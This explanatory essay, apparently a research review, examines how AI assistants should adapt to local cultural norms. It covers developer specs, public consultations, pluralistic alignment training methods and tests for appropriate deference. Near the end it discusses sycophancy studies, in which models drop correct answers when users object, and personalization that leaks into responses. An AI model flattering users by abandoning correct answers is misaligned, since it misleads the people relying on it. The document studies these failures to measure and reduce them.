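Guidelines matter most for unfamiliar populations because context can override them without an explicit request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Background knowledge or the user's history can have the same effect. Objectivity is a user-level default, so context alone cannot change it. Newsroom America reported that, under the October 2026 rules, the model can argue for a particular perspective when asked, but should not do so because it thinks the user would like to hear it. A user who writes in Indonesian might therefore get a more indirect reply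 without requesting it, but should not get a more flattering account of their sales figures.

The new version also covers requests a user may come to regret. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reconsider, but it should not act as if she had already made the decision it predicts she will eventually make. If the woman with the Monday meeting asks for a blunt message, the assistant can warn her once about how the office will react, and should then write the message.

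The ranking protects a user less well against people who outrank her. An adaptation for a whole country would presumably reach the model through training or through a system or developer message. Both kinds of message outrank the user's, and she usually can't see them. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too heavily will lose out to competitors. Competition doesn't protect a pupil whose school chose the assistant for her.

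### Which promises apply everywhere?

OpenAI's "red-line principles" apply to every deployment of its models. They prohibit uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism, manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, and eroding participation in civic life. They also commit the company to protecting privacy. A government that wanted an assistant to help identify its critics would run into these limits whatever contract it had signed. But the principles hardly apply to ordinary advice. For example, an assistant could tell every employee in a country to avoid contradicting a manager without obviously violating them.

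The more detailed promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The clearest are in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a February statement on localization. A localized version may use a different language or tone, but may not alter "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will say in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It will also identify any information added. Users should also have easy access to reliable information critical to their safety.

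The October 2025 Spec contained the same limit in a different form, under which localization could not override anything above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement repeats the limit without the exception, but its disclosure rule implies that the law will sometimes require omissions. The two texts are compatible if OpenAI can omit facts when the law requires it and always tells the user that it has done so.

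OpenAI encourages, but does not require, businesses that build on its models and organizations that administer ChatGPT for their members to follow its consumer promises. It argues that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This is true only where those products are available and affordable.

The gap may affect OpenAI's own example of localization, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which educational institutions provide to their students, so under the wording of the 2025 Spec it seems to be one of the products for which OpenAI only encourages the promises. OpenAI may intend the promises to apply to the pilot, since it presents both in the same statement, but it does not say so.

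Much of what an assistant gets from a curriculum is knowledge, such as what a sixteen-year-old has already covered in algebra, and using it involves no deference. History is less simple. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. The historical evidence supports the Estonian account, so a localized assistant has no reason to change the facts. But someone still has to decide how much of a lesson to spend on the deportations that followed, or on the later experience of the country's Russian-speaking minority. Those decisions affect the "balance of facts", and a student can't easily tell whether they came from the curriculum or the model.

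### What does Anthropic ask of Claude?

In the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues say they want Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values that people from major strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise, without choosing one ethical theory for it. They expect these strands to keep developing. Where they conflict, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give special weight to cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people could accept.

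Broad acceptability differs from deference to a local majority. Most people in the user's city may approve of a rule that women, but not men, must correct colleagues in private, but the acceptance of the women who have to follow it also counts. Presenting the rule as simply the way things are done would be hard to justify to those women, while calling the city's manners backward would be hard to justify to almost everyone else there. Describing the custom and its drawbacks is easier to defend to both groups, although the principle gives little help when the assistant has to choose a single draft.

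Askell and colleagues care more about practical skill than theory. They want Claude to be culturally savvy and to handle ethical tensions sensibly in real conversations, as a person can without having studied philosophy. They also ask Claude to respect choices it would not make itself. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude may express concern but should generally lean towards letting them decide.

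Askell and colleagues leave open how these values should vary by language, so Anthropic has no published standard for deciding whether Claude's extra warmth in Hindi is good manners or a fault. With a rule like OpenAI's limit on localization, an outsider can check the assistant's behaviour against it. But no company could write a rule for every office in every city, and an assistant with good judgement might handle the Monday meeting better than one that applied a rule about tone. That depends on how good its judgement is, and in Pourdavood's test an earlier Claude model hardly adapted its position to the user's country.

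Askell and colleagues do not let businesses that build on Claude turn it against its users. Whatever a business's instructions, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This gives users less information than OpenAI's promise about omissions, which includes giving the reason, but it covers more products because it applies when another company runs the service. The constitution is for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it.

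### Rules from other developers

Developers in several parts of the world now publish model specs, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. In September 2026 Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page document concentrates on keeping humans in control of very capable AI, and Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft put the draft out for public consultation, so the final rules may differ.

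Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025, and wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide its answers on contested subjects. The charter draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and the search for consensus. The country's own institutions set the default instead of asking a foreign company to adapt one. This moves the decision closer to the people who will use the model, but a Swiss user who dislikes the search for consensus still faces a default that doesn't match their preferences, like the woman who values frankness in an indirect office.

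### What happened when companies asked the public?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI assistant should follow. The sample was meant to reflect American adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

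Polis groups voters who tend to vote alike. The organisers then favoured statements that every group supported, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size. One statement has 70% support in each group, while a second has 98% support in group A and 45% in group B. The second is slightly more popular overall (71.5% against 70%), but its consensus score is lower (0.44 against 0.49). The method therefore stops one group from outvoting the other. But it protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to identify them as a group, and it tends to drop the statements people disagree about most. A proposal that assistants should respect local customs even when the user doesn't would probably fail, which would leave the question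 to the company or its annotators.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on principles from members of the American public with one trained on Anthropic's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later made a small change to its product by adding a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Because all the participants were in the United States, the exercise could broaden the default for Americans but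 could not show what people elsewhere wanted.

OpenAI began with pilot studies of about 1,000 people, and acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In 2025 it consulted more than 1,000 people worldwide, who ranked possible answers to prompts on value-laden subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Spec and, according to its release notes, clarified several passages in response in September 2025, including some in the sections on safety limits and on seeking the truth. It did not adopt two changes that participants favoured, concerning erotic writing for adults and political content tailored to a particular audience. OpenAI kept the final decision, which is defensible when a popular proposal carries risks for other people, but it means the consultation was only advisory.

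A worldwide sample of 1,000 also says very little about any one population. If half of the people in a large country agree with a proposal, a random sample of n people will usually give a figure within about

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

of the truth. With 1,000 people from one country, this is 3 percentage points. If the same 1,000 came from 50 countries in equal numbers, each country would have 20 participants and a margin of 22 points. The organisers could not tell a country where 40% agreed from one where 60% did, let alone learn what young women there thought. The margin also assumes random selection. People who can take part in an English-language exercise about AI are likely to differ from their neighbours in other ways.

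When OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, it again asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). An open invitation lets anyone object, including people no survey would have reached. But most replies will come from people who have heard of the Spec and have time to read it, and the replies can't show how many others agree with them.

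### A user's wish, a law and a government's preference

Governments are also asking for influence over assistants. In its localization statement, OpenAI says governments often tell it that a translated system is not enough and that they want "sovereign AI" they help build. It confirms the Estonian pilot and says it is exploring others, without naming the countries. Some arrangements tied to a particular country don't affect what the model says. For instance, OpenAI offers certain customers "inference residency" in the United Arab Emirates, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes as concerning where the model runs.

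Suppose a government asks OpenAI to make ChatGPT follow its code of workplace harmony, but the woman with the Monday meeting has asked for a blunt message. If the code has no legal force, then under OpenAI's promises for ChatGPT it could change at most the tone of the message, and her explicit request should decide that.

If parliament turns the code into law, the assistant should mention it. But a law against publicly embarrassing a colleague would not require the assistant to hide that the figures are wrong. If another law did forbid discussing certain criticisms, ChatGPT would have to say that it had left something out and why. She could then look for the rest elsewhere, or at least know that the answer was incomplete.

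The exception for legal compliance is nevertheless the weakest point in the arrangement, because governments can turn their preferences into law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". A company that complies with such laws follows the state's account of what its people value. Disclosure reduces the harm only partly, and the red lines would stop only the most serious demands.

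OpenAI also does not specify in the statement who in a country may request a change, and it does not promise to publish the requests. A notice in each response informs one user of one omission, so journalists or opposition politicians would need a public list of requests to see, for example, that a government had asked for fifty changes, all about its own record.

### Can tone change without the substance?

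OpenAI's limit on localization assumes that an answer's style can be separated from its content. Three drafts of the user's message show how far the two can be separated. Suppose she has checked the March figure and is certain about it.

1. "The March figure is wrong. It should be 412, not 512."
2. "Thank you for putting this together. I have 412 for March, not 512. Could we correct it before the client sees it?"
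3. "Thank you for putting this together. I may have an old file, but perhaps we could look at March again at some point?"

The second draft changes only the tone. It is warmer than the first, but the coworker still learns which number is wrong and what it should be. The third omits the correct figure, replaces certainty with doubt, and drops the urgency. An experienced colleague in an indirect office might understand it perfectly, because people there know that "perhaps we could look at March again" means "March is wrong", but a new employee from another country might not. Whether a draft keeps the substance therefore depends on the reader, and a developer can't check this by comparing the texts alone.

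Anthropic draws the limit differently. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and rule out even white lies, but they apply these standards only to what Claude sincerely asserts, not to everything it writes on someone's behalf. Claude could therefore draft the line about an old file if the user wanted to spare her coworker embarrassment, although it might mention that the line could make her look unsure. It could not tell her that her own figures might be wrong when it had no reason to think so.

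Developers also disagree with their critics about which qualities are only style. In October 2026, OpenAI retired most of its style guidance, including guidance for the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. If a company can treat love of humanity as style, a partner adapting the assistant for another country might treat frankness the same way.

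The hardest part of the coworker case is the recommendation itself, because an assistant could advise either correcting the man in the meeting or speaking to him privately beforehand, with the same facts and the same friendly tone. If a recommendation counts as substance, OpenAI's limit, read strictly, would stop a localized ChatGPT from favouring the private conversation, even where nearly everyone would advise it. If it does not, a government partner could reverse the advice for a whole country without changing or omitting any facts, and the disclosure rule would not require ChatGPT to mention it. The social norms default that OpenAI added in October suggests that it expects advice to adapt to some extent. A user could then judge the advice for herself only if the assistant also named the custom behind it, for example by saying, "I'm suggesting a private word because many offices in your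 city expect one."

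## How can a model be trained for people who disagree?

A developer can say that an assistant should adapt to local norms, but the assistant will do so only if its training makes that likely. Standard preference tuning makes it less likely because it reduces many people's judgements to one score per response. Researchers call trying to serve people with different values "pluralistic alignment". They have changed nearly every step of the process, from the answers shown to annotators to the text given to the finished model before it replies.

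### Why standard training favours the majority

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it can also be written as a logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Let A again be the advice to correct the coworker in the meeting, and B the advice to speak to him privately. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

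How hard tuning pushes towards high scores depends on w, the weight on a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the tuned one ideally gives A with odds of

(0.7/0.3)^(1/w) to 1.

With a weight of 1, the model recommends speaking up 70% of the time, the same share as among the annotators. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are about 4,784 to 1, so it recommends speaking up 99.98% of the time.

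If the developer offers this model to a population in which only 20% prefer A, almost everyone there gets the advice that 80% of them dislike. The table shows how often users get the advice they don't prefer, both in this population and in one like the annotators.

| Penalty weight | How often the model gives A | Mismatches where 70% prefer A | Mismatches where 20% prefer A |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
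| 1 | 70% | 42% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 36% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 30% | 80% |

As the penalty gets lighter, the model serves people like the annotators better and everyone else worse. A developer that tested the model only on people like the annotators would see steady improvement and miss the decline for everyone else.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces the problem to "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

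Suppose, for illustration, that the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who need it and annoys the other 80%, a loss of one point each. Including it brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the ratings go against it. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data.

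Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With more than two answers, the majority's favourite can therefore lose. Suppose a third piece of advice, C, is to say nothing, and 60% of annotators rank the options A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 0.7. The private word wins, although 60% of annotators would rather speak up. The result depends on which alternatives the developer includes, and annotators can also manipulate it. If the 60% pretended to prefer silence to a private word, their own favourite would win.

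Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which standard each annotator had used. When they trained one version of the model on each half separately, differences between responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, which revealed the hidden disagreement. A developer can use this method to find the responses that divide its raters, even if it recorded nothing about the raters. But the method can't detect disagreement from people who never rated anything.

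### Show the range, follow one view, or match the proportions

If one score for everybody is the wrong target, developers need another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three alternatives.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence suggests it but doesn't settle the matter, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This works for the first question from the woman with the Monday meeting, because an assistant can describe both a public correction and a private word, and how colleagues may react to each. It doesn't help when she needs a single message to send. Somebody also has to decide what is reasonable. Strict reviewers from a plain-speaking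 country might dismiss the private word as evasive, and lenient ones might let the assistant treat a wrong sales figure as a matter of opinion.

A steerable model faithfully follows a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture. The user needs this once she has asked for blunt wording. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad ones encourage stereotyping. Steering the model towards "a woman from this city", rather than towards the frankness she asked for, means guessing her preferences from her demographics.

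A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of people in the city favour a private word, the model recommends it 70% of the time and speaking up 30% of the time. This is useful to a researcher testing a survey on simulated respondents. But a person asking for advice would get an answer picked at random, so two colleagues with the same problem could get opposite answers. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that the model would express harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

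Each aim must also be measured against a particular population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how an average can mislead. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large, choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the combined figure of 50% but is wrong about both groups. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available by mid-October 2026 and found no study meeting their criteria that tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a particular country or subgroup. Most of the evidence about particular populations therefore concerns steering and proportions, even though showing the range is often the better aim for advice.

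### Getting disagreement into the data

A comparison reveals a preference only if the answers differ in the respect that matters. Suppose a model recommends a private conversation in one reply out of 20. If it writes four answers independently, the chance that at least one recommends this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, an annotator who wants that advice cannot choose it, so the data record her as content with some version of speaking up.

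For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed everyday requests to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose among responses that expressed different values. The researchers looked at two contrasts that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and security against self-expression. People within every country differed widely on both. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of the human preferences. In sets of four answers from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values in just 15% of cases, and at least one emphasised security in 30%.

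A simple instruction to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently produce such answers but rarely did so by default. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably help.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the variety mattered for training, using questions from PRISM and an AI judge that consistently chose answers expressing one value. Fine-tuning had little effect when the candidate answers were sampled independently, even when they were PRISM's original answers from 21 different models. When the candidates were deliberately varied answers from a single model, the tuned versions expressed the chosen value better than the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same AI judge selected the training answers and graded the results, the experiment shows that varied answers carry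 more information, but not how well a model would learn from real people, who are less consistent.

The researchers used varied answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 requests, so a developer can see how people disagree about the same answers. For a population with no annotators, the method makes its preferred answer more likely to be among the four, but somebody from elsewhere still has to choose it.

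For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) recruited native speakers to write questions as well as judge answers. Chinese, Arab and Japanese students living abroad searched online for posts about culture shock, which often describe customs that people at home rarely write down. The posts and material from older collections provided 3,490 questions about social norms, everyday habits, opinions, proverbs and cultural facts. Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a ten-point scale, and the researchers tuned smaller models on the best and worst answer to each question.

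Training on native ratings raised the average score of Google's Gemma 2 from 6.5 to 6.9 on questions about Chinese culture and from 5.3 to 5.8 on questions about Arab culture. General preference datasets usually helped less, although they had three to 17 times as many examples. But a small Mistral model with little knowledge of Japan barely improved, from 2.34 to 2.35. A Llama model's score on Japanese culture rose from 2.6 to 5.7 after further training on Japanese text and instructions, and the native ratings then added only 0.3. Ratings seem to improve a model's selection among answers it can already produce, but do much less to supply missing knowledge.

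Many of CARE's questions have correct answers, so part of the gain is in knowledge rather than deference. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did most of the rating. They agreed closely with a second set of annotators, which makes their ratings on customs and proverbs more trustworthy, but so few people can't represent the range of views within a country on contested values.

In one of CARE's experiments, Guo and colleagues trained a model only on questions about foreign cultures, and its score on the native culture fell. A mixture of native and foreign questions worked best. Adding more countries to a dataset may therefore help the populations it covers without helping those it still leaves out.

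### Surveys in place of annotators

Social scientists have already surveyed representative samples of people in many countries where AI companies have few or no annotators. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned these survey answers into training data. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They kept questions about what people ought to do or value and dropped those about how the world is or what respondents do, such as how often they attend religious services.

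For each respondent, an AI model read the person's background and answers to a group of related questions. It then wrote a realistic request, a response that fitted the answers, and one that took a contrasting position. For example, if a respondent considered obedience more important than independence in children, the model might write a request from a parent whose teenager ignores a curfew, with a strict response as the preferred one and a lenient response as the contrast. A second step expanded the responses to read like an assistant's. The released dataset has about 500,000 of these sets, based on 100 respondents from each of 20 countries.

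To check what the conversion had lost, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimization, which tunes a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on a different study, GLOBE, which measured the values of managers in 62 societies. Training reduced each model's distance from its country's GLOBE scores by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India). Telling the original model where the user was from reduced the distance by only 1% to 6%.

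In a blind comparison, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. The probability that they chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not significantly better than chance. With other evaluators, the PLURAL model also beat one trained on Community Alignment in India (62%), but not clearly in Brazil (52%). The researchers had selected dilemmas on which the models differed most, so the gains would probably be harder to notice in ordinary use. They also asked evaluators what was typical, not what they wanted, and Borah and colleagues found that people's own choices often differ from what they think others consider appropriate.

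The trained models also remained much more alike than the countries they were supposed to represent, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, without using the rejected ones, preserved 30%. The survey data contain differences that current training methods lose.

A more faithful model would create another problem, because PLURAL contains responses arguing that men have more right to a job than women, for respondents who said so. The trained models hardly moved on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may have limited the change. A model that followed the survey more closely might help the woman with the resignation letter in a way most of her neighbours would approve of, without mentioning unpaid leave. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave the decision about such values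 to others.

PLURAL is more useful than Community Alignment or CARE for a country without annotators, because it relies on surveys that already exist. It can't help a country those surveys don't cover, and a national sample provides little information about a profession or a small minority. The researchers tested each model on the country it was trained for, so the results don't show whether training on 20 countries would help in a country left out of the training. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to particular decisions, since Yao and colleagues found that people's general values barely predicted their priorities in concrete situations.

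### Keeping groups apart

Once a developer has ratings from different groups, it can stop averaging them by telling the reward model who is asking. The score r(A) becomes r(A, u), where u stands for a user or group:

P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, u) − r(B, u))).

Some methods learn u as a list of numbers from a person's past ratings. Ziems and colleagues also mention Group Preference Optimization, which Sorensen and colleagues describe as an added module that predicts a group's responses from a few examples.

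In the earlier calculation, such a model would learn a score difference of +0.85 for the population in which 70% prefer speaking up, and −1.39 for the one in which 20% do. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it would now almost always advise users in the second population to have a private word, which suits 80% of them, but the other 20% would get the direct advice they want about once in a million replies. A model conditioned on groups can therefore still favor the majority within each group. Conditioning on individuals avoids this but needs evidence about each person, and in PRISM-X the advantage of individual profiles over shared ratings was small.

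These methods can help a new user from an unfamiliar population if some annotators had similar tastes, because a few of her ratings may be enough to match her with them. If no annotator ever preferred a private conversation, the model has no examples of that preference to draw on, however well it describes her.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main assistant unchanged and trains a separate small model on the writing of each community. Each community model comments on a question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all to show the range of views. It can follow one perspective by picking the comment that fits it best and basing its answer on that. It can also match a population by answering once for each comment and averaging the probabilities of the answers, with more weight for larger communities.

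Feng and colleagues trained their first six community models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, mostly American. These models brought the system 26% closer to the distribution of opinion in the United States but only 9% closer in Nigeria. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought the system an average of 6.7% closer to opinion in Nigeria and Kenya, and adding one trained on descriptions of Asian cultures brought it 5.2% closer in Japan and India. The system's results for other countries hardly changed.

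A developer can therefore add a missing population without hiring annotators or retraining the main model. But the population must have produced enough suitable text, and one model for all of Africa is very coarse. Okin's question of who speaks for a group also applies, because the members who write most may be those whom its customs favour. The main model may also leave out what the small models contribute. On average, only 51% of their comments appeared in its final answers.

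### Training for a range or for proportions

Running several models for every question is slow and expensive. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a single small model to present several views. The model lists perspectives and then summarises them for the user. A separate program matches each perspective with at most one item on a reference list, so the model can't earn credit twice for the same idea. The reward combines the share of the reference list covered, the share of the model's perspectives that are distinct, and a small bonus for following the format.

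Suppose the list for the Monday meeting has five perspectives, and the model offers six, two of which are the same. If the model matches four of the five on the list, its coverage is 4/5 and its distinctness is 5/6. Repeating the case for frankness in different words would lower its distinctness without raising its coverage.

After this training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 37% higher on coverage than an OpenAI model with 20 billion, and a trained model also beat a Modular Pluralism-style system by 19%. The weak point is the reference lists of perspectives, which an AI model generated and people then reviewed. If the list omits the reason that people in the user's city avoid public correction, the model gets no coverage reward for mentioning it. The method can therefore make an assistant present more of the views on its list, but it doesn't discover the views of people whom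 the list leaves out.

A model can be trained to match how people's answers divide, rather than to give a single preferred answer. In one American survey, 54% called more federal spending on education a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% opposed it. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small Llama model to give each option a probability equal to its share of the human answers. On survey questions kept out of training, the trained model's average distance from the human answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset.

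Training on one topic also brought the model closer to public opinion on nearly all the others, especially related ones. Training on questions about politics, for example, improved its answers about trust in institutions. But the training also made the model worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. A second version, which learned from answers given on the game show *Family Feud*, told jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its short stories unfinished.

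These results come from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected. The results show that a model can apply what it learns about a population to new questions, but not that it can apply what it learns about Americans to people elsewhere. It would need to do the latter to serve a population absent from its training data.

### Supplying the norm at the time of use

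A developer can also give the assistant the relevant norms just before it replies, without retraining it. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to do this. One writes down the norms that apply to the situation, and the other, which needs no further training, uses them to write the response.

To train the norm writer, Zhang and colleagues took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and turned many of them into three kinds of story, in which someone is about to act, has followed the norm, or has broken it. For the user's office, the stories might describe an employee who plans to correct a colleague, one who corrected him in private, and one who embarrassed him in front of the team. For all three, the correct output is that employees are expected to correct colleagues in private. This teaches the model to separate what people did from what others expected of them.

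The researchers tested the system on 483 questions from SafeWorld, which provides a reference norm for each question. A small Qwen model mentioned at least one matching norm in 52% of its responses on its own and in 77% with the norm writer's help. Training the Qwen model itself on sample responses raised the figure to only 59%. The same norm writer improved the results of all 14 models tested by 14 to 36 percentage points, and the smallest models gained the most.

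Much of this improvement came from writing down the norm first. An untrained norm writer raised the figure to 73%. When two people checked the responses to 50 of the questions, an untrained writer that had seen three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one (75% against 73%), a difference well within the margin of error. Training mattered more on a second collection, CultureBank, where norms from the untrained writer lowered the figure from 81% to 68%, and norms from the trained writer only brought it back to the level without norms.

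Advice that mentions a norm can also be unhelpful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks about sunscreen and the system adds recommendations about culturally appropriate clothing. A traveller might welcome this, but a woman who has lived in the place all her life might not. The norm writer was trained only on statements that favour following a custom, and it has no procedure for resolving conflicts between norms or indicating uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications let users clarify their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it.

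This is the easiest method here to extend to a population that supplied no annotators, because it needs no ratings from them and works with an existing assistant. Its accuracy depends on what the norm writer has learned about the place, and Eriksson and colleagues found that even leading models often misjudge how societies differ. A developer could reduce the risk by using norms that local people have checked. If the assistant also shows the norm to the woman with the Monday meeting, she can compare it with practice in her own office and tell the assistant to disregard it if the two differ.

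## How can one test whether an assistant defers appropriately?

Zhang and colleagues judged their norm writer by how often responses mentioned a relevant local norm. An assistant that mentioned a norm in every response would score very well, even with users who only wanted advice about sunscreen. A single score for "cultural alignment" has the same weakness, because it rises whenever a model's answers move closer to those of a population, whether or not they should.

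Suppose a developer tests two models on 200 requests. In 100 of them, the assistant should adapt to the user's background, for example by telling the woman with the Monday meeting how her colleagues will take a public correction. In the other 100, it should hold its position, for example when a client is about to sign a contract based on wrong figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adapts where it should (of 100) | 90 | 60 |
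| Adapts where it should not (of 100) | 60 | 10 |
| Under-deference errors | 10 | 40 |
| Over-deference errors | 60 | 10 |
| All errors | 70 | 50 |

A test that used only the first 100 requests would put A well ahead, but B makes fewer errors overall.

The total treats all errors as equally harmful. If each under-deference error does harm u and each over-deference error does harm o, A's total harm is 10u + 60o and B's is 40u + 10o, so A is the better model only if u is more than five-thirds of o. That might be true of requests about tone, where adapting needlessly does little harm. Weighting each request separately would be better still, since keeping quiet about the contract could do much more harm than a stiff email. The developer should fix the weights before seeing the results, or it could choose the ones that favour its own model. With equal weights, A would be the better model if more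 than 62.5% of real requests called for adaptation, because it would make fewer errors.

### Poor judgement or a habit of adapting?

B might have won because it judges requests better, or only because it adapts less often. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model scores each request for how strongly it calls for adaptation, and adapts when the score passes a cutoff. B could lower its cutoff until it adapted in 90 of the first 100 requests, as A does. If the scores for both sets of requests follow bell curves of equal width, B would then adapt in 40 of the others, compared with A's 60, so B's judgement is better.

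Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, applied this theory to stored preferences, which an assistant should use in some contexts and ignore in others. They measured the share of fitting preferences that a model applies, a, and the share of unfitting ones that it suppresses, s, and combined them as

2as / (a + s).

Model A would score 0.55 on this measure and Model B 0.72, while a model that always adapted would score zero. Earlier tests of personalization often left out the second share. *BenchPreS* (2026), one of the datasets that Jang and colleagues used, includes about twice as many preferences to suppress as to apply in each context.

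A tester who only asks a model what it would do could badly overestimate how well it behaves. When Jang and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 only whether each preference in BenchPreS applied, it correctly rejected 99% of the unfitting ones. When it wrote responses, the same preferences leaked into its text so strongly that an AI judge scored the leakage 9.44 out of 10. A small Mistral model rejected 84% of the unfitting preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write an answer. Across the models, having to write an answer made them more likely to apply a preference, but they largely kept their ability to tell fitting preferences from unfitting ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from the decision score therefore reduced leakage.

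Tests of sycophancy also need two measures. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without new information, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that readily adopt a user's position also tend to adopt one from a source described as reliable. Methods that reduced the first tendency also reduced the second, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 among frontier models. A developer that measured only sycophancy could therefore make its assistant less responsive to evidence without noticing. For example, the assistant should change its advice if the woman with the Monday meeting adds that her coworker has asked people to correct him openly.

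### Building a fair test

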